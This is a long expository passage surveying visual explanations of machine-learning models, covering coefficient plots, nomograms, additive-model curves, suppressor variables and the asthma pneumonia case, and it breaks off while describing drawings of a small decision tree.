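# Visual explanations of linear models, decision trees, ensembles and deep networks

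## What can be drawn when a model is explained

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. It takes input variables, or features, such as a person's age, the words of an email or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction, which can be a number, a class or a probability. Visual explanation techniques turn such a function, or one of its predictions, into something a person can look at. The results include bar charts of weights, tree diagrams, lists of rules, effect curves, heat maps over photographs and synthetic images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020), a short history and review of the field, lists several purposes for explaining models: discovering knowledge in data, and debugging, justifying, controlling and improving the model.

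### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the results to a constant. For example, an invented model of monthly rent might be rent = 300 + 10 × floor area in square metres + 60 × balcony, where balcony is 1 or 0. Logistic regression adapts this to probabilities. A sum can take any value, but a probability p must stay between 0 and 1, so the sum gives the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 (log-odds 0) to about 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.98, so a weight's effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

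Each inner node of a decision tree compares one feature with a splitting value, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end holds a class label or, for numerical targets, an average (Burkart and Huber, 2020, *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*). The usual algorithms build the tree from the top down and never revise a split. A tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, whereas a linear classifier divides it with a flat plane.

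An ensemble combines the outputs of many models, usually decision trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their outputs or takes a vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Ensembles often outperform standard deep networks on tables in which each column has its own meaning, according to *Visual Analytics and Human Involvement in Machine Learning* (Eisler and Meyer, 2020).

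A deep network passes numbers through many layers of small computational units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it; the result is the unit's activation. Training fixes the weights, while the activations change with every input. Unlike the weights of the rent model, most of a network's weights connect one unit to another and have no named feature attached, so a reader would learn very little from a bar chart of them.

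### What a picture can show

The simplest thing to draw is the model's own parameters. For the rent model, a chart with two bars, one for floor area and one for the balcony, shows the whole model except the constant. But parameters are no longer a good guide to a model's behaviour when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If a balcony adds 100 to the rent in the city centre and 20 on the outskirts, no single bar can show its effect correctly in both places. Wickham, Cook and Hofmann make the general point in *Visualizing statistical models* that an analyst can know a statistical model's formula and every fitted number in it and still not know what the fitted model looks like.

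A plot can show a model's input-output behaviour without requiring access to its internals. To make one, the analyst samples many points from the space of possible inputs, runs the model on each, and plots the predictions among the real data. Examples include a curve of predicted rent against floor area and a map that colours every combination of two features by predicted class. However, sampling easily produces unrealistic inputs, such as a flat of 20 square metres with six rooms. The training data contained no such flat, and Molnar and colleagues warn that predictions for such inputs can lead to misleading interpretations.

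A picture can also explain a single prediction, usually by showing attributions, numbers that assign each feature its share in the result. These shares are measured against a reference called a baseline. For example, the rent model predicts 1,160 for a flat of 80 square metres with a balcony. If the average flat in the data has 60 square metres and half the flats have balconies, the average prediction is 930. Measured against this average, floor area receives 200 and the balcony 30, which together make up the difference of 230. Measured against an empty baseline of zero square metres and no balcony, they receive 800 and 60. Both charts correctly explain the same prediction of the same model, so a chart of attributions is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

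Finally, analysts can draw internal representations, which matter mostly for deep networks. For each input, the activations of one layer form a long list of numbers. An analyst can compress each list to two coordinates and plot every photograph in a collection as a point, so that photographs with similar activations tend to lie close together. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of such displays, cautions that the result depends heavily on the compression method and that popular methods are sensitive to their settings. Clusters in such a plot may therefore come partly from the compression method.

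Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, and a local explanation describes why it gave one prediction. The whole diagram of a decision tree is global, while the path that one applicant takes through it is local. Burkart and Huber stress that a local explanation holds only for its own input and others close to it. In the example above, the value of 200 for floor area applies to one flat, and a small flat would have a negative value, but readers are easily tempted to generalise from the one they see.

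### Drawing a model, summarising it or replacing it

A model can be visualised in three ways, which carry different guarantees. The first is to draw the model itself, such as the weights of a small linear model or the unordered if-then rules of an interpretable decision set. This involves no approximation. The second is to summarise the model's behaviour by feeding it inputs and condensing the outputs into a curve or a ranking. The third is to draw a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original model's outputs.

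To build a surrogate, one runs the original model on a set of inputs and trains a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, on its predictions as if they were the true answers. The surrogate is global if the inputs cover the whole data set and local if they come from the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction. The approach is attractive because it works for any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for treating models as black-box functions because this lets developers choose the model and the form of the explanation separately.

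The price is that the picture now shows a different model. Fidelity is the term for how closely an explanation matches what the original computes. For surrogates one can measure it directly. Write b(x) for the original model's output on input x and w(x) for the surrogate's. With an error measure S, the average disagreement over n inputs is

(1/n) × [S(w(x₁), b(x₁)) + … + S(w(xₙ), b(xₙ))],

and the lower this number, the higher the fidelity. For classifiers the error measure can simply count mismatches. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes the procedure as an ordinary accuracy test in which the black box takes the place of the truth. Fidelity is thus distinct from accuracy, and a surrogate that copies a bad model without error has perfect fidelity.

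A picture of a model can be easy to read and still misrepresent the model. Suppose a model raises an alarm if a machine is cold while running or hot while idle. Among 100 readings, 30 come from cold running machines and 20 from hot idle ones, all with an alarm; 30 come from hot running machines and 20 from cold idle ones, all without. An analyst fits a surrogate tree with a single question. The best question is "Is the machine cold?", with an alarm for yes and no alarm for no. This tree agrees with the model on 60 of the 100 readings and is wrong for all 40 idle machines. A tree that also asks whether the machine is running would agree on all 100, but it needs two more questions. The single question fails because temperature and running state interact, and a tree that uses only one of them cannot show the interaction.

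*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model superfluous, so every real surrogate is wrong somewhere. It adds that if a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% is wrong cannot trust any of it. This is slightly too strong for outputs, since one can run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree. The objection is much harder to answer for reasons, because features in real data often move together, and two models can then give nearly identical predictions from entirely different features. If the monitored machines had a lamp that lit up whenever they ran, a surrogate could use the lamp where the original uses a motor sensor, and comparing outputs on the existing data would not reveal the difference. *The Secrets of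 Machine Learning* (2019) discusses a case with higher stakes, in which the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score of criminal risk. It treats the case as a warning that a variable such as race can be important in the explanation model without being important in the black box.

Attributions are also hard to test because they make no prediction to compare with the model's, so the tests in use are indirect. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), these tests differ in their details, but broadly all change the input features that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. This can create unrealistic inputs, so a poor score may be due to the test as much as to the explanation.

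### Why size decides the method

A linear model with three weights fits in one chart, but one with several hundred features and interaction terms is too large to read, and so is a deep tree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, since an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This argument relies on simulatability, which means that a person can take in the entire model and work out its output by hand in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, so in practice researchers set a limit. For example, the benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still follow them.

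As a decision tree gets deeper, a global picture of the whole tree grows much faster than a local picture of one prediction. A tree with ten levels of questions can contain up to 1,023 of them, but any single prediction passes through ten at most, so the path for one case is easy to draw even when the full tree is too large to read. In a large ensemble, even the local picture becomes too large. A forest of 500 such trees can have 512,000 leaves, and a single prediction involves up to 5,000 comparisons.

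Deep networks are even harder to draw in full. At one pixel per weight, a network with a billion weights would fill about 120 high-resolution (4K) screens, and hardly any of the pixels would mean anything on its own. Diagrams of units and connections also become unreadable beyond a modest size. Hohman and colleagues report that large ones turn into "hairballs" in which crossing lines hide any pattern. Designers respond by grouping units and bundling lines, which already summarizes the network rather than showing all of it.

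One option is to shrink the model before drawing it. The lasso, a method for fitting linear models, sets many weights to exactly zero, and pruning shortens trees. If the smaller model is the one put into use, the picture is complete, though the predictions may be worse. Otherwise the picture has to be a summary, which leaves out part of the model's behaviour, sometimes an important part. In the machine monitor example, the model raises an alarm for 60 of the 100 machines when all are set to cold, and for 40 when all are set to hot. A chart of average behaviour would correctly show a modest fall from 60% to 40%, but it would hide the more important fact that the change in temperature reverses the output for every machine.

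### Two research communities

The subject's statistical roots go back to the early nineteenth century, when Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used linear regression. According to Molnar and colleagues, statisticians kept models readable by restricting their form in advance, whereas machine-learning researchers let models grow as complex as predictive performance required. Researchers have actively studied learning with trees and rules since the mid-twentieth century. Random forests came with a built-in measure of feature importance. Interest in explanation grew rapidly around 2015, a few years after a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and methods that work for any type of model have multiplied since.

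Researchers in information visualisation, who study how people read charts and interactive displays, also took up interpretability. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022), a review of 200 papers from twelve years, dates the field's work on interpretability to roughly fifteen years before the review. This work overlapped with that of machine learning researchers in the use of images. A 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus, which projected what a network had learned back into pixels, is often credited with making visualisation popular in machine learning, although pictures of neural networks are considerably older.

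*Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on 23 earlier surveys and sorts displays by what the software captures from a model: input data, training configuration, structure, parameters, transient state (such as activations), outputs, and changes over time. Among 128 visualisation papers from 2010 to 2024, 93.8% show outputs, and the most common purpose is evaluating performance, at 69.5%. Most of these papers thus help a user see how well a model predicts, which does not explain why it makes those predictions. Papers on structure and transient state are fewer but are cited more than their number would suggest. Wu and colleagues find that work on these inner mechanisms has declined in recent years, but this finding calls for some caution because the corpus comes from a single family of conferences, language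 models rather than people coded 82 of the 128 papers, and studies of network internals may simply appear at machine-learning venues instead.

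## Linear and additive models: weights, nomograms and curves

### Coefficient plots

A linear model with few features is small enough to draw in full. The usual drawing is a coefficient plot, which has one row per feature, a dot at the feature's weight, a horizontal bar through the dot for the confidence interval and a vertical line at zero. Take an invented logistic regression that predicts an illness from age in years, smoking (1 for smokers, 0 for everyone else) and body mass index (BMI), a person's mass in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres:

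log-odds of illness = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × smoker + 0.1 × BMI

A 60-year-old smoker with a BMI of 30 has log-odds of −6 + 3 + 0.8 + 3 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69.

The plot needs confidence intervals because each weight is an estimate that would be somewhat different in another sample of patients. The standard error measures this variation. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the dot. If the model has the right form and researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true weight. If the standard errors are 0.01 for age, 0.5 for smoking and 0.03 for BMI, the intervals are 0.03 to 0.07, −0.18 to 1.78, and 0.04 to 0.16. Smoking has the dot furthest from zero, but its interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with smoking having no effect at a given age and BMI. The weight for age is only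 0.05, but that is five standard errors from zero.

Correlated features widen the intervals. If the data also contained waist size, which rises and falls with BMI, many ways of splitting the effect between the two would fit about equally well. Both intervals could then include zero, even though dropping both features would clearly make the predictions worse.

Readers should not compare the dots with one another, because each weight is in log-odds per unit of its feature and the choice of unit is arbitrary. Measuring age in decades changes its weight to 0.5, and measuring it in months changes it to about 0.004, but the predictions stay the same. A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. If the standard deviations are 15 years for age, 5 for BMI and 0.43 for smoking (a quarter of the patients smoke), the results are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.35, which reverses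 the order of the raw weights. But these numbers depend on who is in the sample. In a study of people between 60 and 65, the rescaled weight of age would be much smaller even if each year of age mattered just as much.

### Building a nomogram

A nomogram is a chart for computing a model's prediction with only a ruler. It gives each feature an axis in the feature's own units and converts all of them to one scale of points. Building one for the illness model starts with choosing a range for each axis, here 20 to 80 for age and 20 to 40 for BMI. Multiplying the width of each range by the feature's weight gives the largest change in log-odds that the feature can cause within that range. The largest of these changes, here 3.0, counts as 100 points, so one unit of log-odds equals 33.3 points for every feature.

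| Feature | Range | Weight | Change in log-odds | Axis length in points | Points for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 to 80 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| BMI | 20 to 40 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Smoker | no or yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Every axis starts at 0 points, at the value with the lowest contribution. A 20-year-old non-smoker with a BMI of 20 therefore has 0 points in total and predicted log-odds of −6 + 1 + 0 + 2 = −3. The last step is to draw a scale of total points above a scale of probabilities, matched by the rule log-odds = −3 + 0.03 × points. A probability of 0.1 lies at 27 points, 0.5 at 100 and 0.9 at 173. The probability marks are unevenly spaced because log-odds are not a linear function of probability. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 14 points, and from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 27.

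The reader finds the patient's value on each axis, goes straight up to the points scale, and adds the three results. The example patient has 66.7 + 33.3 + 26.7 = 126.7 points, which lies directly above 0.69 on the probability scale.

Age has the smallest weight in this model but the longest axis. The length of an axis shows how much the prediction changes from one end of the feature's plotted range to the other, which is usually closer to what readers want to know than the raw weight. However, the length depends on the range the analyst plots. If the analyst extends the BMI axis to 60 to include a single patient, it spans 4.0 log-odds and becomes the longest axis, even though the model has not changed.

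### Naive Bayes and support vector machines

The French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented nomograms in 1891. Much later, Lubsen and co-authors used one to show a logistic regression for diagnosing heart attacks, so that physicians could work out the probability on paper. *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Under this assumption, the log-odds are again a sum, made up of the log-odds in the whole data set and one term for each feature value.

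Their example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Of 2,201 people, 711 survived, so the overall odds of survival were 711 to 1,490, or 0.48. In first class the odds were 203 to 122, or 1.67. The term for first class is the logarithm of the ratio of the first-class odds to the overall odds, which is 1.25. Being female has the largest term, 1.74, and gets 100 points. First class then gets about 70 points and being a child slightly less than 50, so a child in first class has about 120 points and a survival probability of about 80%.

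Zero points on this chart means the average of the data set, and values that lower the chance of survival have negative points, such as about −30 for men. A reader can leave out an unknown value. In the usual logistic regression nomogram, each axis starts at zero and the reader needs every value. Možina and colleagues also draw confidence intervals on the axes and for the result, for example 0.87 to 0.92 for a woman in first class. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from limited data, and the independence assumption can also bias the estimate. When Možina and colleagues aligned their chart with the logistic regression nomogram for the same data, the two looked very similar except for the position of the crew. The crew were all adults and mostly men, so naive Bayes counts much of the disadvantage of being male twice, once under sex and once under crew.

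Support vector machines (SVMs) are harder to draw. An SVM compares a new input x with training examples xᵢ and computes

output = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where yᵢ is the class of the example (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its influence, b is a constant and K, the kernel, is a measure of similarity. The linear kernel multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products. An analyst can then collect all terms that belong to one feature, and the result is an ordinary weight, so the nomogram works as before. More flexible kernels mix the features, and the output no longer splits into one term for each.

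One solution is to restrict the kernel. According to *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016), earlier nomograms for SVMs by Jakulin and colleagues used kernels that decompose into parts with one or two features each. These nomograms show non-linear effects as curves instead of straight axes. They can show an interaction between two features only if the analyst first divides one of them into categories.

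Van Belle and colleagues leave the SVM unchanged but replace each axis of the nomogram with a colour bar. The colour at the patient's value represents a number of points, and a coloured area shows the joint effect of two features. The reader looks up the points in a legend, adds them and converts the total into a risk with another colour bar. Colour bars can show effects that rise and then fall, which a straight axis cannot show clearly. However, people read shades of colour less accurately than positions along a line, which was one of Možina and colleagues' arguments for using axes.

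The colour chart is exact for linear kernels and for polynomial kernels up to the second degree. The square (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² contains only terms with one or two features, which fit on the chart. The cube also contains 6x₁x₂x₃, a three-way term that no bar or flat area can show. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance), has the same problem with more than two features, because the exponential of a sum is a product, here with one factor per feature. Van Belle and colleagues expand such kernels into terms with one feature, terms with two, and a remainder. They drop the remainder and report how reliable the resulting picture is.

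How much this loses depends on the kernel's settings. A wide RBF kernel has a small γ, and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u for small u, so the product is nearly a sum and the remainder is small. With a narrow kernel the remainder can be large, and the chart then shows a different model from the one in use. Van Belle and colleagues therefore point out that when several settings predict equally well in cross-validation, those with a wider kernel or a lower polynomial degree are more likely to be explainable.

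### Large weights on uninformative features

Coefficient plots and nomograms correctly show how a linear model computes its output. Readers often want to learn from them which features carry information about the outcome, but a large weight is poor evidence of that. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this argument about brain recordings, where researchers commonly read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a mental task.

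Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the brain signal of interest plus noise, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a weight plot makes the two channels look equally important, although x₂ alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

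The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on channel x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92 and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The sign of a weight is also not a reliable guide to whether a feature rises or falls with the outcome.

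Whether this matters depends on the model's purpose. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs accurate predictions, and the weight of −1 helps provide them. A surgeon who relied on the same weights to find the tissue that supports a mental function could cut in the wrong place.

To find the channels in which the signal is present, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern. For a model with a single output ŝ, the entry for feature i is

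aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ),

the covariance of the feature with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. With several outputs the formula becomes A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where W holds the weights, Σₓ the covariances of the features and Σ_ŝ those of the outputs. In the two-channel example, let the signal have variance 1 and the noise variance 4, and let them be uncorrelated. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4. Multiplying by the weights gives 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for the first channel and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for the second. The output has variance 1, so the activation pattern is 1 and 0, and only the first channel remains.

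If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the feature's weight times its variance, up to a common factor, so a feature with zero weight also has a zero entry in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues note that features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. Most tables of medical or economic data also have correlated features.

The weights are still needed to show how the model computes its output, because the pattern shows only which features vary with that output in the data. If x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays fixed, the output falls by 1, as the weight indicates. The pattern's zero for x₂ would wrongly suggest no change.

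A medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex and so gives sex a substantial weight. A clinician who sees this weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

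Suppression also has a causal description. In the two-channel example, the signal and the noise both affect x₁, which makes x₁ a collider in a causal diagram. The signal and the noise are unrelated overall, but among recordings with the same value of x₁, more noise must mean less signal. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, treat suppression and this collider bias as two descriptions of the same phenomenon. Collider bias explains why the weight of x₂ is negative, because a weight describes the effect of a feature with the others held fixed, and holding x₁ fixed creates a relation between the signal and the noise that does not otherwise exist.

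### How often the problem arises

Wilming and colleagues tested the argument on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels with known informative pixels. The class of an image changed the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance unrelated to the class changed the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The right half therefore contained no information about the class. At each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set and compared many explanation methods.

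Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen informative pixel above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation patterns scored close to 1 at the highest signal strength. The classifiers were almost always right at that strength, but their raw weights still marked the upper right corner as important, although it held only the disturbance. The local surrogate method LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when one feature is shuffled. Some methods gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, which held only the signal.

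These scores depend on Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance, which counts a feature only if it has a statistical relation to the outcome on its own. Activation patterns measure almost exactly that relation in linear data of this kind, so they are almost certain to score well. Methods meant to describe the model's computation score poorly because the test measures something else. The definition also excludes features that matter only in combination with others. The machine monitor from the previous section raised an alarm for machines that were cold while running or hot while idle. Half of the running machines and half of the idle ones had an alarm, so the running state on its own has no relation to the alarm, but no model can predict the alarm correctly without it. Martin and Haufe also stress that features can together carry information that none of them carries alone.

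The later *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived the outputs of popular methods for a two-feature problem of the same type. Several methods give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the features are correlated, while activation patterns and a few others that take the data distribution into account give it exactly zero. The effect therefore does not come from small samples, though the derivation does not show how large it is in real data.

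Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues had unusually weak signals. In one simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the signal made up 10% of the data and a single disturbance made up 60%. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used real recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient. They invented two experimental conditions, added an artificial signal to the recordings for one, and varied the signal's strength and how many of the 38 usable channels contained it. Then they trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked which channels had the largest weights.

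Channels without a signal ranked highly only when the signal was weak, and in most cases they were unlikely to appear among the top ten. The simple alternative of testing each channel separately missed many real signals when they were weak and flagged channels without a signal when the real signals were strong.

This shows that weight maps can be roughly right, but it is weak evidence for trusting any particular map. All recordings came from one patient, and the paper acknowledges that it did not vary the correlation between channels, which is what produces suppressors. The results were best for strong signals spread over many channels, but the paper says that real recordings of this type often contain a signal in only a few. It also acknowledges that an analyst cannot easily tell which of the simulated situations a real data set resembles. Computing the activation pattern takes one line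 of code, so it makes sense to plot it next to the weights and look closely at any feature for which the two disagree.

### From weights to curves

A weight forces the effect of a feature to be a straight line. In the illness model each additional point of BMI adds 0.1 to the log-odds, whether the person is underweight or obese. If very thin people also have a higher risk, no weight can express it. A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each product of weight and feature with a curve:

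g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant, and g is the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome or the identity for a numerical one. Each f is a function of a single feature, often called a shape function. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), Hastie and Tibshirani introduced this class of models, and Lou and colleagues later argued that they are intelligible. Because each function depends on only one feature, an analyst can show the whole model by plotting all the functions side by side. Each curve shows the exact function that the model adds up, whereas a partial dependence curve averages the outputs of some other model.

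Reading a GAM is like reading a nomogram. The reader finds the patient's value on each horizontal axis, notes the height of the curve there, and adds the heights to the constant. Software usually shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the data, so a positive height means an above-average contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the heights are in log-odds, and their effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. A steep section of a curve may therefore change the probability only slightly for patients whose risk is low.

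Methods for fitting GAMs differ mainly in the form of the curves. Splines, which join short polynomial pieces, give smooth curves. Explainable boosting machines build each curve from many small decision trees that use only one feature. Each tree is a step function, and so is the sum of the trees, so hundreds of trees can be shown as one plot per feature. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes these machines as logistic additive models with piecewise constant curves. Steps can follow a sudden change that a spline would smooth over, such as the effect of a treatment that doctors start at a fixed age. They can also follow noise, so a small jump in a range with few patients is unreliable.

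The curves are easier to misread when there are more than two classes. The model computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities by comparing them. Adding the same curve to the scores of all classes changes every plot but none of the probabilities, so the curve for one class can rise while the probability of that class falls. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions that an additive model must meet to avoid such misleading plots, and a procedure that adjusts a trained model to meet them without loss of accuracy.

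Correlated features create a similar ambiguity even with two classes. If two features always move together, a model can shift part of one curve to the other with almost no change in its predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable because different sets of curves can express the same model.

### The asthma case and suppressors in curves

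The best-known use of these plots comes from a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues on predicting the risk of death from pneumonia. Their additive model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Asthma looked beneficial in the records only because hospitals treated these patients as urgent cases and gave them intensive care, which reduced their deaths.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary treatment, 5% die under intensive care, and 10% of all other patients die. If every patient with asthma receives intensive care, the records contain only the 5% death rate for asthma, and a model fitted to them gives asthma a term of about −0.75 log-odds. The term correctly predicts outcomes under the hospital's current practice. But if the hospital used the model to decide who can go home, it would withhold from patients with asthma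 the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

In an additive model, the asthma term has its own plot, which a doctor can question, whereas a more complex model could contain the same error without anyone noticing. The analyst can also delete the term without changing the other plots. This only partly fixes the error, because a correlated feature such as inhaler use may account for part of the same effect. The method also relies on a reader who knows enough medicine to find the plot odd, so an equally wrong term for an obscure laboratory value would probably go unnoticed.

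Activation patterns would not have exposed the problem with the asthma term, because asthma really is associated with survival in these records. They can, however, expose suppressors in an additive model. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) argues that the curves of GAMs mislead readers in the same way as the weights of linear models, because a feature can have a pronounced curve and no relation to the outcome. The paper's method, PatternGAM, applies the earlier formula to curves. It divides the covariance between the height of a feature's curve and the model's output by the variance of that output, using the output before it is converted to a probability.

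In slides presented in March 2026, Clark and colleagues apply the method to a model of deaths in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. Some features had a curve but were uninformative on their own. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction. A third group predicted death on their own, but the model did not use them in combination with the other features. The usual curves correctly show what the model does with all these features, but a reader who saw only those curves would have misjudged how the features relate to death.

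### Interactions: heat maps and conditional curves

A GAM has no interactions, which makes its predictions much worse on some data. The usual extension, GA²M, adds functions of selected pairs of features. Each pair term is drawn as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and the contribution shown as colour. These maps are exact, but the effect of one feature is spread over its own curve and every heat map in which it appears. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a model of hourly bicycle rentals, where a reader has to combine one curve with seven heat maps to learn the effect of the hour. The hour also has no unique contribution, since each pair term belongs to two features jointly.

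The paper proposes drawing several curves for one feature, each labelled with the condition under which it applies. In the bicycle model, the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and one for days off, with a broad peak around midday. At 8 am the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. The fitting procedure starts with an accurate black-box model that captures the interactions. For each feature, it uses a small decision tree to find conditions within which the feature's effect is nearly the same for all cases, and it keeps only the trees that help most to reproduce the black box. Finally, it fits one curve per condition to the original data.

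The resulting plots can understate how much a prediction changes. In the bicycle model, the curve for temperature depends on the hour, because temperature matters by day but hardly at all at night. When the hour moves from 6 to 7, the model also switches to a different temperature curve, so the prediction changes by 36 to 334 rentals more than the plot for the hour indicates. A dotted line marks where this additional jump occurs and an arrow shows its direction, but the plot does not show its exact size, which depends on the other features.

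On 24 real data sets, conditional curves did at least as well as ordinary GAMs, if differences smaller than the variation between test runs count as draws. Their raw scores were sometimes slightly lower, for example an accuracy of 84.1% against 86.8% on a small set of appendicitis cases. They were clearly less accurate than an explainable boosting machine with heat maps on 11 of the 24 sets and clearly more accurate on one. For bicycle rentals, the typical error was 100 for the plain GAM, 62 for conditional curves, 55 for the version with heat maps and 39 for XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees. The plots of conditional curves are therefore simpler partly because the model is cruder. For example, between 8 and 10 am on a working day, the conditional model lowers every prediction by 353 rentals, while the heat-map model lowers most of them by between 257 and 430, depending on the other features.

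More conditions narrow the gap in accuracy but make the plots harder to read. Each additional tree level can double the number of curves, from two to four to eight. According to the paper, a reader can take in two curves at a glance but not eight.

They also tested the plots on 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals, once with conditional curves and once with a curve and heat maps. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heat maps, and the advanced or expert group got 65% and 31%. These percentages average only two questions, and most of the overall difference comes from the one about how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, where the results were 40% and 12%. On the other question, they were 68% and 56%.

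The paper cautions that the study did not balance the order of the displays or the difficulty of the data. All participants saw the conditional curves first and practised with them on an artificial model, where they answered 83% correctly. They saw the heat maps only with the bicycle data. The practice may have favoured the conditional curves, and fatigue may have lowered scores on the heat maps. Even with the better display, participants got almost half of the answers on real data wrong.

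## Decision trees: drawing the splits

A decision tree can represent interactions without extra curves or heat maps, because each split applies only to the cases that reach it. If smoking matters mainly for older patients, the tree can split on smoking only in the branch for older patients.

### Growing a small tree

Take an invented group of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. The usual algorithm tries every feature and every possible cut-off and checks how well each split separates ill patients from healthy ones. A common measure for this is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p is ill, it equals

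2 × p × (1 − p),

which is the chance that two random draws from the group give one ill and one healthy patient. It is 0 when all patients have the same diagnosis and 0.5 when half are ill. For the whole group, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

A split at age 50 gives 40 older patients (24 ill) and 60 younger ones (6 ill). Their impurities are 0.48 and 0.18. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.30, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.12. The older group is more mixed than the full sample, so the improvement comes entirely from the younger one.

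If no other split does better, the algorithm keeps this one and repeats the search within each group. Here it leaves the younger patients together and divides the older ones into 20 smokers (16 ill) and 20 non-smokers (8 ill). This lowers the impurity of the older group from 0.48 to 0.40. Each of the three leaves predicts its majority: ill for older smokers and healthy for everyone else. The tree is wrong for 18 patients (6 younger patients, 4 older smokers and 8 older non-smokers), compared with 22 if it used only the age question.

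### Three drawings of the same tree

A node-link diagram has the question "Aged 50 or over?" in a box at the top. The line for "no" leads to a leaf for the younger patients, and the line for "yes" leads to a second box, "Smoker?", with two leaves below it.

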